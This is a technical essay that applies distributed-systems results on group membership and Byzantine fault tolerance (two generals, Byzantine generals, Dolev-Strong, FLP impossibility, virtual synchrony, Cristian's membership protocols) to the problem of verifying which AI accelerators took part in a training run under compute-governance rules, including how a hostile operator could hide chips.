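# Group Membership and Byzantine Fault Tolerance in the Attestation of AI Chips

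## The problem of establishing which chips were present

Group membership is the problem of keeping an agreed list of the machines in a system while some of them join, leave or break down. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if it keeps working correctly when some of its machines behave arbitrarily, which includes sending false or contradictory messages. Researchers have worked on such problems since the 1970s, mainly for databases, aircraft controls and data centres. The theory also bears on a newer question in AI governance, which is how an outsider can find out which AI chips took part in a computation when the inspected party owns every machine able to report on it. Nobody appears to have published work applying the membership theorems to AI chips, so the link has to be inferred at several points.

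AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. One accelerator is far too small to train a leading AI model, so developers connect thousands of them with fast links to form a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

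Suppose a rule requires developers to report any training run above a certain amount of computation, and every chip has an accurate meter. The verifier, the outside party doing the checking, still needs readings from all the chips to get the right total. The operator owns or runs the chips and controls their network, power and hosts (the ordinary server computers they plug into). An operator who hands over readings from only nine tenths of the cluster understates the run without falsifying any reading. O'Gara and colleagues call this selective reporting, and it is why they want to know which devices a cluster contained.

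*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification along the same line, into checking that declared uses of computing power are what the operator claims and ruling out undeclared uses. The paper deals with whole data centres under agreements between states. A roster, meaning the list of chips said to have been present in a given period, raises the same two questions about individual chips.

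### How a chip proves its identity

A chip can prove its identity only if it holds a secret key that its owner cannot copy. The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds this key and uses it to sign statements. Only the secret key can produce these signatures, but anyone with the matching public key can check them. An attestation report is a signed statement from the root of trust about the chip's identity and configuration. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the report from a current Nvidia GPU with the relevant security features contains measurements of the chip's state and data identifying its firmware and driver. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes today's attestation of processors, GPUs and network chips as a patchwork that still has to grow to cover a whole data centre.

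The verifier needs a reason to believe that a public key belongs to a real chip. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes two ways to get one. The manufacturer can sign a certificate for a public key whose matching private key exists only inside the hardware. Alternatively, the verifier can keep a database of public keys, which limits its trust to particular devices. A database suits a roster well because the verifier cares about each chip's identity as well as its make.

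A signature alone does not show when a report was signed, since the operator could store a report on Monday and present it on Friday. The verifier therefore sends an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, as a challenge. The root of trust includes the nonce in its report and signs the whole report. If the signature is valid under the public key and the nonce matches the one sent, the chip signed the report after the verifier generated the nonce and before the reply arrived. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a working draft, defines freshness similarly, with the nonce tying the evidence to the current request. The nonce dates only the signing because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, a chip may have taken its measurements at boot and kept them until a challenge came.

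A valid reply also doesn't establish where the chip was. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which studies how customers can identify rented GPUs by timing them, warns that a machine can forward a challenge to a second machine elsewhere and pass back its answer. An operator could similarly collect a genuine signature from an accelerator in another building, or from one on a test bench with no link to the cluster. In what follows, "present" therefore means only that the chip was powered on, within the operator's reach and able to sign at some time in the period. Showing that it was also connected to the other chips and computing requires separate evidence.

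### A thousand chips, 990 declared

As a running example, suppose an operator runs 1,000 identical accelerators, numbered 1 to 1,000, and controls their hosts, network and power. It declares chips 1 to 990 but not the last ten. The verifier has the manufacturer's list of public keys, one for every chip of that model ever made. The list does not record who has each chip now or whether the chip still works.

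A roster can be wrong because it lists a chip that was absent (a false entry) or omits a chip that was present (a missing entry).

An operator might want false entries to hide that it has resold chips to a buyer barred from having them. Signatures make this hard, because if chip 400 left the building last month and the operator can no longer reach it, the operator cannot answer a new challenge under its key. This protection depends on the keys staying secure. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the device, or the factory process that puts keys into devices, can forge evidence.

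An operator can omit a chip's entry without forging anything. Chip 995 has an honest root of trust, which would sign any challenge that reached it, but the operator's host sits between the chip and the verifier and drops the challenge. The verifier could send challenges for every key on the manufacturer's list, but most of those chips belong to other people and would not reply either, so chip 995 would not stand out. Sales records would help by tying chip 995 to this operator, but the operator could then claim that the chip had died. O'Gara and colleagues note that accelerators in large clusters fail often enough for operators to have to swap units, so the claim would be believable. The verifier could not check it from the messages alone, because neither a dead chip nor a withheld one sends any.

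Alpay and Alpay face the same problem with a different method. Their method needs no secret key, but they concede that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the test. As location evidence, a quick reply shows that a machine is near, because a signal cannot travel faster than light, but a slow reply shows very little, because the host can add delay. Similarly, a valid signed report establishes that a chip was present, but a missing report establishes nothing.

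Ordinary attestation can tolerate missing answers because a party that fails to answer normally harms itself. In the scheme of Birkholz and colleagues, the party relying on the result initially assumes that a device does not comply. A bank's server that cannot prove it is in a good state, for example, receives no transactions. The incentive reverses when the roster is used to enforce a limit on computation, because an operator over the limit gains from every chip that fails to answer. Birkholz and colleagues do not discuss rosters, so this reversal is an inference, though a simple one.

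Grouping chips into servers can make it harder to establish which chips were present. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large router made of many slots, in which a single main slot gathers the other slots' evidence and sends it to the verifier with its own description of the router's layout. In a server with several accelerators, the host would be the natural choice for that role, but the operator controls the host.

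There are two kinds of remedy, neither of them cryptographic. One is to restore the penalty for silence. Baker and colleagues mention that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. This works for chips the verifier already knows the operator has, since the operator could have to produce a dead chip or be presumed in violation. The other remedy, for chips the verifier does not know about, is to gather evidence from outside the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists physical counts, in which inspectors match chips to their unique identifiers, and power accounting, in which they compare the electricity a data centre draws with what its declared chips should need. Ten extra chips running as hard as the other 990 would add about one per cent to the chips' power draw, so inspectors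 would have to predict the normal draw more closely than that to notice them.

### Kinds of fault

Distributed-systems theory classifies faults by what a faulty machine may do, regardless of cause. The usual definitions come from Fischer's *The Consensus Problem in Unreliable Distributed Systems* (1983) and Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*.

- **Crash fault:** the machine follows its protocol and then stops for good. Chip 12 burns out and never signs again.
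- **Omission fault:** the machine follows its protocol, but some messages it sends or should receive are lost or withheld. Chip 995 signs every challenge that reaches it, and the host throws the replies away.
- **Byzantine fault:** the machine may do anything, including lie and collude. Somebody has extracted chip 300's secret key, and the operator now signs whatever reports it likes in that chip's name.

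In the second example, the chip did not fail, but the theory still counts it as faulty, because Fischer treats a broken link as a failure of one of the two machines it connects. This matters for the roster because many of the theorems hold only while the number of faulty machines stays below some fraction of the total, and an operator that controls every host can, in an afternoon, make as many chips as it likes count as faulty.

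Dwork and colleagues also distinguish Byzantine faults with signatures from Byzantine faults without them. With signatures, a faulty machine can sign any false message as itself but cannot forge another machine's signature. Attestation fits this case as long as the keys are safe. Signatures do not prevent equivocation, which is telling different parties contradictory things. Whoever holds chip 300's key can sign a statement of one firmware version for one verifier and a different version for another, and neither verifier will notice until they compare the statements.

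Fischer used the word "Byzantine" for accidental failures as well as deliberate attacks. He wrote that engineers' folklore is full of systems that failed in bizarre ways, and that assuming the worst is the conservative choice when nobody can describe the likely failures in advance. Which of these failure models fits a chip held by a hostile operator depends mostly on how much of the chip's internals the operator can access.

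### What silence means depends on timing

A missing reply shows that something failed only if the verifier knows how long a reply can take. A synchronous network has known upper limits on how long a message takes (Δ) and on how much faster one processor can run than another (Φ). If every message arrives within one second and a chip needs at most one second to sign, a reply that has not come three seconds after the request proves that something failed. An asynchronous network has no such limits. Chip 12's reply may still be on its way, and Fischer notes that nobody can then tell a failed machine from a slow one.

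Real networks lie somewhere between, and Dwork and colleagues defined two versions of this middle ground, which they called partial synchrony. In the first, the limits exist but nobody knows them, as when replies from the cluster always arrive within some fixed time that the verifier has never learned. In the second, the limits are known but hold only after some unknown moment, as when an outage ends at some point on Tuesday and every later message takes less than a second. Dwork and colleagues reject guessing a value for Δ and treating anything slower as faulty, because a guess that is too low soon makes every machine count as faulty. A verifier with a one-second deadline could strike hundreds of working chips off the roster during a busy hour.

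All this assumes that delays are accidental, but in the example the operator runs the network and can delay any message for as long as it likes. The verifier can still set a deadline and penalize the operator for each declared chip that misses it. This gives the operator a reason to let chips 1 to 990 answer, but it has no effect on chips 991 to 1,000, which the operator never declared.

A second distinction, between safety and liveness, separates what a verifier can catch from what it can only wait for. Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens and a liveness property that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, made this exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states σ and a property P as a set of such sequences:

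- P is a safety property if every σ outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in P.

"No chip enters the roster without a fresh signature" is a safety property. If the roster ever lists chip 400 without one, no later event can undo the violation. "Every working chip eventually appears on the roster" is a liveness property. No finite record can show that it has been violated, because chip 995 might still respond after any period of silence.

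A roster covers a period with an end. This makes "every working chip appears on the roster by midnight on Friday" formally a safety property, because a missing entry can't be corrected after midnight. But the verifier still can't tell from its log whether the property was violated. If chip 995 is missing from the roster, that is a violation only if the chip was working on Friday, which the log doesn't record.

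The protocols of Dwork and colleagues separate the same two guarantees. The machines never reach contradictory decisions, however badly the network behaves, but they are sure to reach a decision only if the time limits eventually hold. Schiper, in *Practical Impact of Group Communication Theory*, finds this separation in all the main consensus algorithms from 1985 to 1991.

The last term is the view, a numbered version of the member list that holds until the next version replaces it. View 7 might list chips 1 to 990; if chip 12 then burns out, view 8 lists the other 989. Birman's *A History of the Virtual Synchrony Replication Model* gives the example of a group of five processes. The system drops two that it suspects have crashed, and every remaining member receives the same new list. Birman adds that the two may have been healthy but cut off from the network. Dropping them makes sense for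 a database, since nobody can use an unreachable copy. But a chip roster built the same way would omit a working chip whenever the operator blocked its membership messages, even if the chip kept computing with its neighbours over other links.

### Three tasks and their theorems

"Establishing which chips were present" can mean three different jobs, and different theorems govern each of them.

The simplest method is collection, where one verifier gathers reports and writes the roster. Fischer defines the consensus problem as getting all the non-faulty processes to agree on the same value. In a closely related problem, interactive consistency, they agree on a list with one entry per process, and the entry for each non-faulty process must be the value it started with. A list of 1,000 entries reading "present" or "absent" closely resembles this. However, both definitions require several parties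 to agree, and collection has only one verifier. The well-known limits on consensus therefore do not apply to collection, although Fischer does not draw this conclusion. Collection also does not depend on an honest majority. The verifier checks each signature separately, so even if the operator had stolen the keys of 999 chips, the remaining chip's report would be as reliable as before. Collection is limited by the safety of the keys and by reports that never arrive.

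The chips may instead have to agree among themselves, so that they can enforce a limit without waiting for an outside party. O'Gara and colleagues describe such a design, called the adjustable cap. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of the chips it communicates with, and blocks connections beyond a maximum number of chips. Only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change that maximum.

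Capping each chip's partners requires no agreement, since each chip can count its own, but it doesn't limit the size of the cluster. If the 1,000 chips are arranged in a ring and each is connected to the 250 nearest on either side, no chip has more than 500 partners, yet data can travel round the ring to all 1,000. To hold the total at 500, the chips must agree on a single list of members, even while some members fail, get replaced or (if a key has leaked) send different lists to different neighbours. This is the group membership problem, and the theorems about how many faulty members a group can survive apply to it in full. O'Gara and colleagues point to another weakness, which a shared list would not fix, that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between two nominally separate clusters.

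The remaining task is for several verifiers who distrust one another to keep a shared record, as rival states would have to if they checked each other's data centres. Suppose the operator shows chips 1 to 990 to one verifier and chips 11 to 1,000 to another. Each counts 990 and is satisfied. If they pool their reports they find all 1,000, because anyone holding a signed message can tell who signed it, whoever passed it on. They cannot date each other's messages as easily, because the second verifier did not choose the first one's random number and has only the first one's word for when it was made. Birkholz and colleagues describe a marker that a distributor sends to everybody at intervals, which would solve this if the verifiers could find a distributor they all trusted.

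Agreement theorems also apply to the shared record, but the faults that matter there are those of the verifiers' own machines. The theorems limit how many verifiers can lie before the honest ones end up with different records, and this limit does not depend on the number of chips. Agreement does not make the record complete. If the operator hides the same ten chips from every verifier, the records will match but will all omit those chips.

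## 1975 to 1988: the first limits on agreement

A shared cap and a shared record both require agreement, and between 1975 and 1988 researchers worked out under what conditions machines can agree. They mostly considered unreliable computers rather than hostile owners, so each result needs to be rechecked before anyone applies it to a roster.

### Two generals

The oldest result needs only two machines and a link that sometimes loses messages. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described the difficulty in 1975, and Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, told it as a story about two generals camped on separate hills. They win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley between them. One general proposes attacking at dawn, but will not attack until he hears that the proposal arrived. The other sends a confirmation,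 but then will not attack until he hears that it arrived.

More confirmations can't guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee one, and consider the shortest such exchange. Whoever sends its last message hears nothing afterwards, and so attacks whether or not the message gets through. The receiver must also attack in both cases, or one general would sometimes attack alone. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and leaving it out gives a shorter exchange that also works, which contradicts the choice of the shortest. Dahlin adds in *CS 439*, a set of university lecture notes, that the generals cannot reach agreement even if every message happens to arrive and no machine crashes.

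A roll call ends with the same kind of unacknowledged message, the chip's signed reply. This is harmless if the verifier only needs to receive the reply, because the chip doesn't need to know whether it arrived. It becomes a problem when the chip's behaviour has to match the roster, for example if a chip may run only when the roster lists it. A chip that runs as soon as it has replied will run unlisted if its reply is lost, but if it waits for a signed receipt, a lost receipt leaves it idle even though it is listed. No protocol removes both errors, but the designer can choose between them, and a regulator would presumably prefer the idle chip.

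### Three machines and one liar

In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport studied how machines can agree when some of them send false messages. They assumed a perfect network, in which messages always arrive with negligible delay and the receiver always knows who sent them. The goal is interactive consistency, which means that the working machines agree on a list with one entry per machine. In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed, wrongly, that three processors were enough to tolerate one faulty one.

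*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the best-known version of the argument. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. One of the three may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because a loyal commander told him to.
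2. Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports "retreat". Lieutenant 1 now holds exactly the same two messages as before, so he attacks again.
3. Lieutenant 2 holds an order to retreat and a report of "attack". He would hold the same messages if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 had lied about it, so he retreats.
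4. Two loyal lieutenants have now done opposite things.

The same problem arises when the order is a membership notice. If chip 1 tells chip 2 that it is staying in the group and tells chip 3 that it is leaving, neither chip 2 nor chip 3 can work out from unsigned messages which of the other two is lying.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust this argument, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results, and refer them to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof. They then extend the result to larger groups by simulation. Suppose a method let 999 chips agree despite 333 liars. Three generals could each simulate 333 of the chips. A single traitor would account for at most 333 liars, so the method would let three generals agree despite one traitor, which is impossible. Without signatures, then, n machines can tolerate f liars only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

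Four machines, one acting as commander and three as lieutenants, can reach agreement even if one of them lies. The commander sends each lieutenant an order. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, then takes the majority of his three reports, or a fixed default if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct reports out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same result.

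To handle more liars, the lieutenants repeat the procedure recursively. The method in the 1982 paper takes up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. For 1,000 chips and 333 liars, that number has 975 digits. Lamport and colleagues also show that approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many loyal generals as exact agreement. The same reasoning would apply to chips that needed only a rough count of their group.

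This kind of agreement also guarantees little about the entries for faulty machines. Pease and colleagues allow such an entry to have any value, provided every correct machine records the same one. If somebody has stolen chip 300's key, the correct chips will all list the same firmware version for it, but that version may be false. If a host blocks everything chip 995 sends, they will all record a blank for it.

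### Signatures and deadlines

The three-general argument works because Lieutenant 1 cannot check what the commander told Lieutenant 2. If the commander signs his orders, Lieutenant 1 can check. If a treacherous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, they catch him as soon as they exchange the signed orders, since nobody else could have produced both. Both lieutenants then hold the same two orders and apply the same rule, such as retreating when the orders conflict.

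With more traitors, one of them can hold back a second signed order until the last moment and show it to a single loyal lieutenant, who then has no time to pass it on. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, deal with this by requiring every machine that relays a value to add its own signature. A machine accepts a value in round k only if it carries k different signatures. A value that first appears in round f + 1 therefore carries f + 1 signatures, of which at most f can come from faulty machines, so at least one correct machine signed it earlier and sent it to everybody. A machine never has to relay more than two values, because two conflicting signed values prove the sender faulty.

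The modern statement of the theorem, as given by the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), is that one sender can broadcast a value to n machines in f + 1 rounds despite f liars, for any f below n. Dolev and Strong proved that the worst case requires f + 1 rounds whatever kind of message the machines use, even if the faulty machines only fail to relay messages. By the 1983 journal version, they had reduced the number of messages to one proportional to n × f, which for 1,000 chips and 333 liars is some modest multiple of 333,000.

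All this depends on deadlines, because a lieutenant can act only once he knows that no further order is coming. Lamport and colleagues calculate that a machine must wait k(μ + τ) from the start for a message with k signatures, where μ is the longest time needed to produce and deliver a message and τ is the largest difference between two correct clocks. With a maximum delay of one second and clocks that agree to a tenth of a second, the wait for 334 signatures is a little over six minutes. They also report that without synchronised clocks, or something equivalent, no solution exists if messages can travel arbitrarily fast, even when the traitors' only misbehaviour is silence.

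*Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds*, among other papers, gives the figure n = 2f + 1 for signed messages with known delays. This figure is for a different task, in which every machine starts with an opinion and the group must adopt any opinion that all the correct machines share. If half the machines are liars that behave exactly like honest machines with the opposite opinion, the honest machines cannot tell which half to follow. A chip announcing its own presence is a single sender, so 1,000 chips can build a common list from their announcements despite any number of liars. But a vote on whether chip 12 has died depends on the opinions of many chips, so the honest chips must be in the majority.

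### No limit on delay

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) drops the deadlines and proves that no deterministic protocol can then guarantee even a weak form of agreement. The result holds even if no machine lies, at most one stops, and the network delivers every message exactly once, after a delay of any length. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1, and the protocol need only ensure that some machine eventually decides on a value, that no two machines decide differently, and that both values are possible outcomes.

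The root of the trouble is that a silent machine may be dead or merely slow. If the others wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may turn out to have been alive and about to tip the result. To turn this into a proof, Fischer and colleagues look at the state of the whole system, including the messages still on their way. Call a state open if the machines could still end up with either value, and settled if only one value remains possible. (The paper's words are bivalent and univalent.)

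The proof first shows that at least one starting state is open. Suppose every starting state were settled, some on 0 and some on 1. Changing one machine's input at a time would eventually turn a state settled on 0 into one settled on 1, so at some step a single machine's input must flip the outcome. But that machine might have crashed before the start. The others would then never receive its input, and would have to decide the same way in both cases.

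The harder step is to show that the system can remain open. This requires showing that, from any open state, the network can delay any waiting message until a moment when delivering it leaves the outcome open. If there were no such moment, there would be two states, one step apart, where delivering the message in the first settles the outcome on one value and delivering it in the second settles it on the other. The step and the delivery happen either at different machines or at the same one.

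- At different machines, the order of the two events makes no difference to where the system ends up, so it cannot decide the outcome.
- At the same machine, suppose that machine falls silent just beforehand. The others have to decide without it, since it may be dead. But it is only slow, and when it resumes, its pending steps can still settle the system on either value, although the others have already chosen one.

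Both cases lead to a contradiction, so an open state can always lead to another open state, and the network can keep the protocol in open states forever. It takes the machines in turn and delivers each one's oldest message, so every message arrives. In the resulting run, no machine crashes and no machine ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, because the protocol must be ready to continue without any one machine.

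A network is very unlikely to deliver messages in exactly the wrong order for ever by accident, but an operator who controls the scheduling could try to make it do so. Fischer and colleagues mention two ways round the theorem in their conclusion, more realistic assumptions about timing and protocols that finish only with probability 1. Failure detectors, components that flag machines as possibly failed but can be mistaken, later provided a third.

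The same paper also shows that agreement is possible with no limit on delays when some machines are dead at the start and nobody knows which, provided that more than half are alive and none dies while the protocol runs. With 1,000 chips, each chip broadcasts its number and waits to hear from 500 others. It then tells every chip which 500 it heard from, and waits for the same report from every chip it learns about in this way. All the chips that finish can use these reports to work out the same core group of at least 501 members. The chips could run this protocol at power-on to agree on a list of chips that were certainly present. However, the list might omit a working chip whose messages were slow, and if one chip dies while the protocol runs, the rest can be left waiting.

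### 499 crashes or 333 liars

Partial synchrony, where limits on delay exist but are unknown or hold only eventually, gives results between these extremes. Dwork and colleagues found that agreement then requires at least 2f + 1 processors to tolerate f with crash or omission faults, and at least 3f + 1 to tolerate f with Byzantine faults, with or without signatures. A group of 1,000 chips could therefore tolerate at most 499 crashed chips or 333 Byzantine ones.

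The limit on crashes can be proved by splitting the group in half. Suppose a protocol for 1,000 chips could survive 500 crashes. If chips 501 to 1,000 are dead and the rest all start with 0, chips 1 to 500 must eventually decide 0 by themselves. Likewise, if chips 1 to 500 are dead and the rest all start with 1, chips 501 to 1,000 must eventually decide 1. Now suppose every chip is alive, the lower half starts with 0 and the upper half with 1, and the network delays all messages between the halves until both have decided. Each half receives exactly what it would have received if the other were dead, so the lower half decides 0 and the upper half decides 1.

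With 499 crashes the split no longer works, and Dwork and colleagues give a protocol that tolerates that many. A chip may propose a value only if it is acceptable to 501 chips, and may decide on it only after 500 chips have locked it. Chips that have locked a value reject any other unless they are notified of a more recent lock. Because 501 and 500 add up to more than 1,000, a proposal for any other value would need the support of at least one chip that had locked the original.

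The argument about liars divides the chips into three groups and shows why signatures stop helping. Chips 1 to 333 start with 0, chips 668 to 1,000 start with 1, and the 334 chips in between are liars. With the low-numbered chips, the liars act as if every chip had started with 0 and the high-numbered chips were dead. With the high-numbered chips, they act as if every chip had started with 1 and the low-numbered chips were dead. The network delays all messages between the two honest groups until the first has decided on 0 and the second on 1. The liars have signed contradictory statements with their own keys, and comparing the statements would expose them, but the honest groups can't do that until after they have decided.

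| Faults among 1,000 chips | Known limit on delay | Partial synchrony | No limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or omission | any number | 499 | 0 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number, for one sender's signed value | 333 | 0 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 333 | 333 | 0 |

In *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (2012), Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen attribute the requirement of more than 3f machines to equivocation. If all machines share a broadcast channel, so that a faulty machine has to send the same message to every other machine, more than 2f are enough. Later work showed that trusted hardware that prevents a machine from sending conflicting messages can reduce the number in a similar way.

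### When the operator runs the network

These figures assume that n is known. Roughgarden's *The Dolev-Strong Protocol* lists among that protocol's assumptions that the set of participants is fixed and known in advance, and that all participants know each other's public keys. For a roster this is circular, because the list of participants is what the verifier is trying to find out. If the operator's 990 declared chips run an agreement protocol under partial synchrony, they can tolerate 494 crashes or 329 Byzantine faults, but chips 991 to 1,000 are not part of it. Using the manufacturer's full list of keys doesn't solve this. If the manufacturer has made a million chips, the 999,000 held by others all count as faulty, which is far more than half.

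The operator runs the network, so limits on delay cannot be assumed either, which rules out the "known limit" column of the table. The assumption of partial synchrony also fails if the operator never lets the network settle down. Dwork and colleagues note that a network that can lose any number of messages is at least as bad as an asynchronous one.

Their protocols still never produce two contradictory decisions, which is somewhat useful to a regulator. Suppose the operator cuts the cluster into two halves of 500, hoping that each will adopt its own member list and continue as a separate group. Neither half has the 501 chips needed to install a new view, so the protocol stalls instead of splitting.

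If the chips go on computing under the last agreed view, the operator can keep a convenient member list for as long as it likes by blocking membership messages. To prevent this, each view can be made to expire and the chips to stop when it does, so that blocking the messages shuts down the cluster. The hardware then enforces the penalty for silence, which requires each chip to have a clock that the operator cannot slow down.

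The bound on the number of faults is harder to defend. In a data centre where machines break down independently, allowing for 499 failures out of 1,000 is very generous, but a hostile operator can exceed that number at will. Lamport and colleagues considered what they called "malicious intelligence", and their example was a working processor run by a person who wants to disrupt the system. They treated it as a reason to use strong cryptographic signatures. Signatures stop such a person from forging other machines' messages, but do not limit how many machines the person controls.

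If the participants are the hosts and every host is hostile, the theorems guarantee nothing. Dwork and colleagues require consistent decisions only from correct processors, and such a cluster has none. A protocol running on 1,000 hostile hosts could output any member list the operator wanted without violating any condition of the theorem.

The system can tolerate more faults if the chips themselves are the participants. The hosts then become part of the network, where they can delay or drop messages but cannot forge them. This requires each chip to run the agreement protocol inside its protected part. If a root of trust signs whatever the host gives it, the host can make it sign two contradictory membership messages, which is a Byzantine fault even though nobody has broken into the chip. With the protocol running inside, a chip whose keys and code are intact commits omission faults at worst.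 As long as all the chips are intact, the limit is 499 rather than 333.

Even honest chips need some way to reach one another. Lamport and colleagues show that no protocol can guarantee agreement between two loyal lieutenants if traitors relay every message between them. They also show that, with signed messages, agreement is possible as long as the loyal generals form a connected network among themselves. In a cluster, this is a reason to send membership messages over the direct links between accelerators instead of through the hosts. The operator can still unplug the cables, but doing so would also disrupt training if the chips need those links for it.

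The assumptions fit a handful of verifiers much better than they fit the chips. The verifiers know who the others are, run their own machines, and can choose a network that the operator doesn't control. They can also tolerate delays. Three rival states that sign their messages and accept a limit of one day per round could pass a report from any one of them to the others in two rounds, or two days, even if one of the three lies. If they cannot agree on any limit, they need a fourth state.

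## 1987 to 2001: agreeing on a membership that changes

The protocols described so far assume a fixed set of machines. In a working cluster, the set changes as accelerators burn out and technicians replace them. In the mid-1980s, researchers began to treat agreement on the member list as a separate problem. Nearly all of this work assumes that machines may crash but never send false messages.

### Virtual synchrony

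A process is a running program, and a process group is a set of processes that others can address under one name. Schiper traces the idea to a 1985 paper on the V System, an operating system in which programs could join a group, leave it or send it a message. Groups create a new problem when a member disappears while its last message is still in transit. Some of the remaining members may receive the message before they learn of the departure, some afterwards, and some not at all.

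In *Exploiting Virtual Synchrony in Distributed Systems* (1987), Birman and Joseph proposed hiding this disorder from the programmer. In a virtually synchronous group, every member appears to observe each broadcast, failure and recovery at the same moment. The idea became the core of Isis, a Cornell University toolkit for building fault-tolerant programs.

The 1987 paper gave no precise specification, as Schiper points out, but many others followed. Chockler, Keidar and Vitenberg compared them in a 2001 survey, *Group Communication Specifications*. In these definitions a machine "delivers" a message when it hands it to the program that will use it, which may be some time after the message arrives. Applied to chips, the main properties are:

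- A chip that installs a view is a member of that view, and the view numbers it sees only go up.
- If two chips deliver the same message, they deliver it in the same view. A stricter version also requires this to be the view in which the sender sent it.
- If two chips both go directly from view 7 to view 8, they delivered the same messages in view 7. This property is view synchrony, which the survey calls virtual synchrony.

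Suppose view 7 contains chips 1, 2, 3 and 12, and each chip keeps a total of the group's computation by adding up everyone's meter readings. Chips 1, 2 and 3 have each reported 400 units. Chip 12 sends its own reading of 400 and burns out. The message reaches chips 1 and 2 but not chip 3, so two chips now have a total of 1,600 and one has 1,200. A view-synchronous protocol repairs this before it changes the view:

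1. One chip proposes view 8, with chips 1, 2 and 3 as members, and all three stop sending new messages.
2. Each tells the others which messages it received in view 7.
3. Chip 1 forwards chip 12's reading to chip 3.
4. All three install view 8 with a total of 1,600.

If the reading had reached nobody, all three would have installed view 8 with a total of 1,200, which also satisfies the rule.

View synchrony covers only chips that move together from one view to the same next view. Suppose chip 12's reading reached only chip 2, which reported a total of 1,600 to the verifier and then burned out too. Chips 1 and 3 would move to a new view without it and report a total of 1,200. The verifier would then hold two signed totals that disagree, even though every chip had followed the protocol, so such a discrepancy isn't evidence of cheating.

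### Membership with deadlines

In *Reaching Agreement on Processor Group Membership in Synchronous Distributed Systems*, Cristian (1991) defined exact requirements for group membership. A project to build an American air traffic control system partly funded the work. Cristian assumed a network with enough spare routes that every message between working machines arrives within a known time, so two machines can lose contact only if at least one has failed.

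His core requirement is that machines in the same group hold the same list and see the same sequence of changes. Machines that all kept an empty list would meet it, so he added that every machine must be on its own list. A permanent list of every machine would meet both requirements, so he also set two time limits, one for a new machine to join and one for a crashed machine to be removed from every surviving machine's list.

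Cristian proposed three protocols. In periodic broadcast, every member regularly announces its presence to all the others. In the attendance-list protocol, the members form a ring and pass a list around it, and any member that does not receive the list in time calls for a new group. In neighbour surveillance, each member regularly sends a message to the next member in the ring, and that next member calls for a new group if the message does not arrive.

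The table applies these protocols to 990 chips, each linked to eight others. The time between checks (T) is one minute, a broadcast takes at most one second (B), and a single message takes at most a hundredth of a second (d). The formulas are Cristian's, but they leave out his small allowances for clock differences and scheduling.

| Protocol | Messages per check | Longest time to detect a crash | For 990 chips |
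|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic broadcast | about 6.9 million | T + B | 61 seconds |
| Attendance list | 990 | T + 990d + 2B | 72 seconds |
| Neighbour surveillance, one crash | 990 | T + d + 2B | 62 seconds |
| Neighbour surveillance, k crashes in a row | 990 | kT + d + 2B | 100 minutes for k = 100 |

In the last row, each machine happens to crash just before it would have reported its neighbour. An operator could cause this on purpose. To move 100 chips to another building, it could switch them off in ring order, one a minute, and the first would stay on every chip's list for about 100 minutes. Neighbour surveillance, though a reasonable choice against random failures, is therefore a poor defence against an operator who knows the order of the ring.

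No protocol can check n members with fewer than n messages. With only n − 1, at least one member sends nothing. If the protocol treats silence as normal, it will miss a crash, and if it treats silence as a crash, it will remove a working machine. Every chip on a roster therefore has to keep sending messages.

All these figures depend on the network. If it splits, Cristian noted, some machines may receive an announcement on time while others don't, and their lists diverge. He said designers faced a dilemma because protocols that rely on known delays always finish on time but can produce contradictory lists when the network splits. Protocols that don't rely on known delays avoid contradictory lists, but they need a majority of the machines and may take any length of time. He left open whether one protocol could always prevent contradictory lists and also finish on time whenever the network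 was timely.

### Removing whoever is suspected

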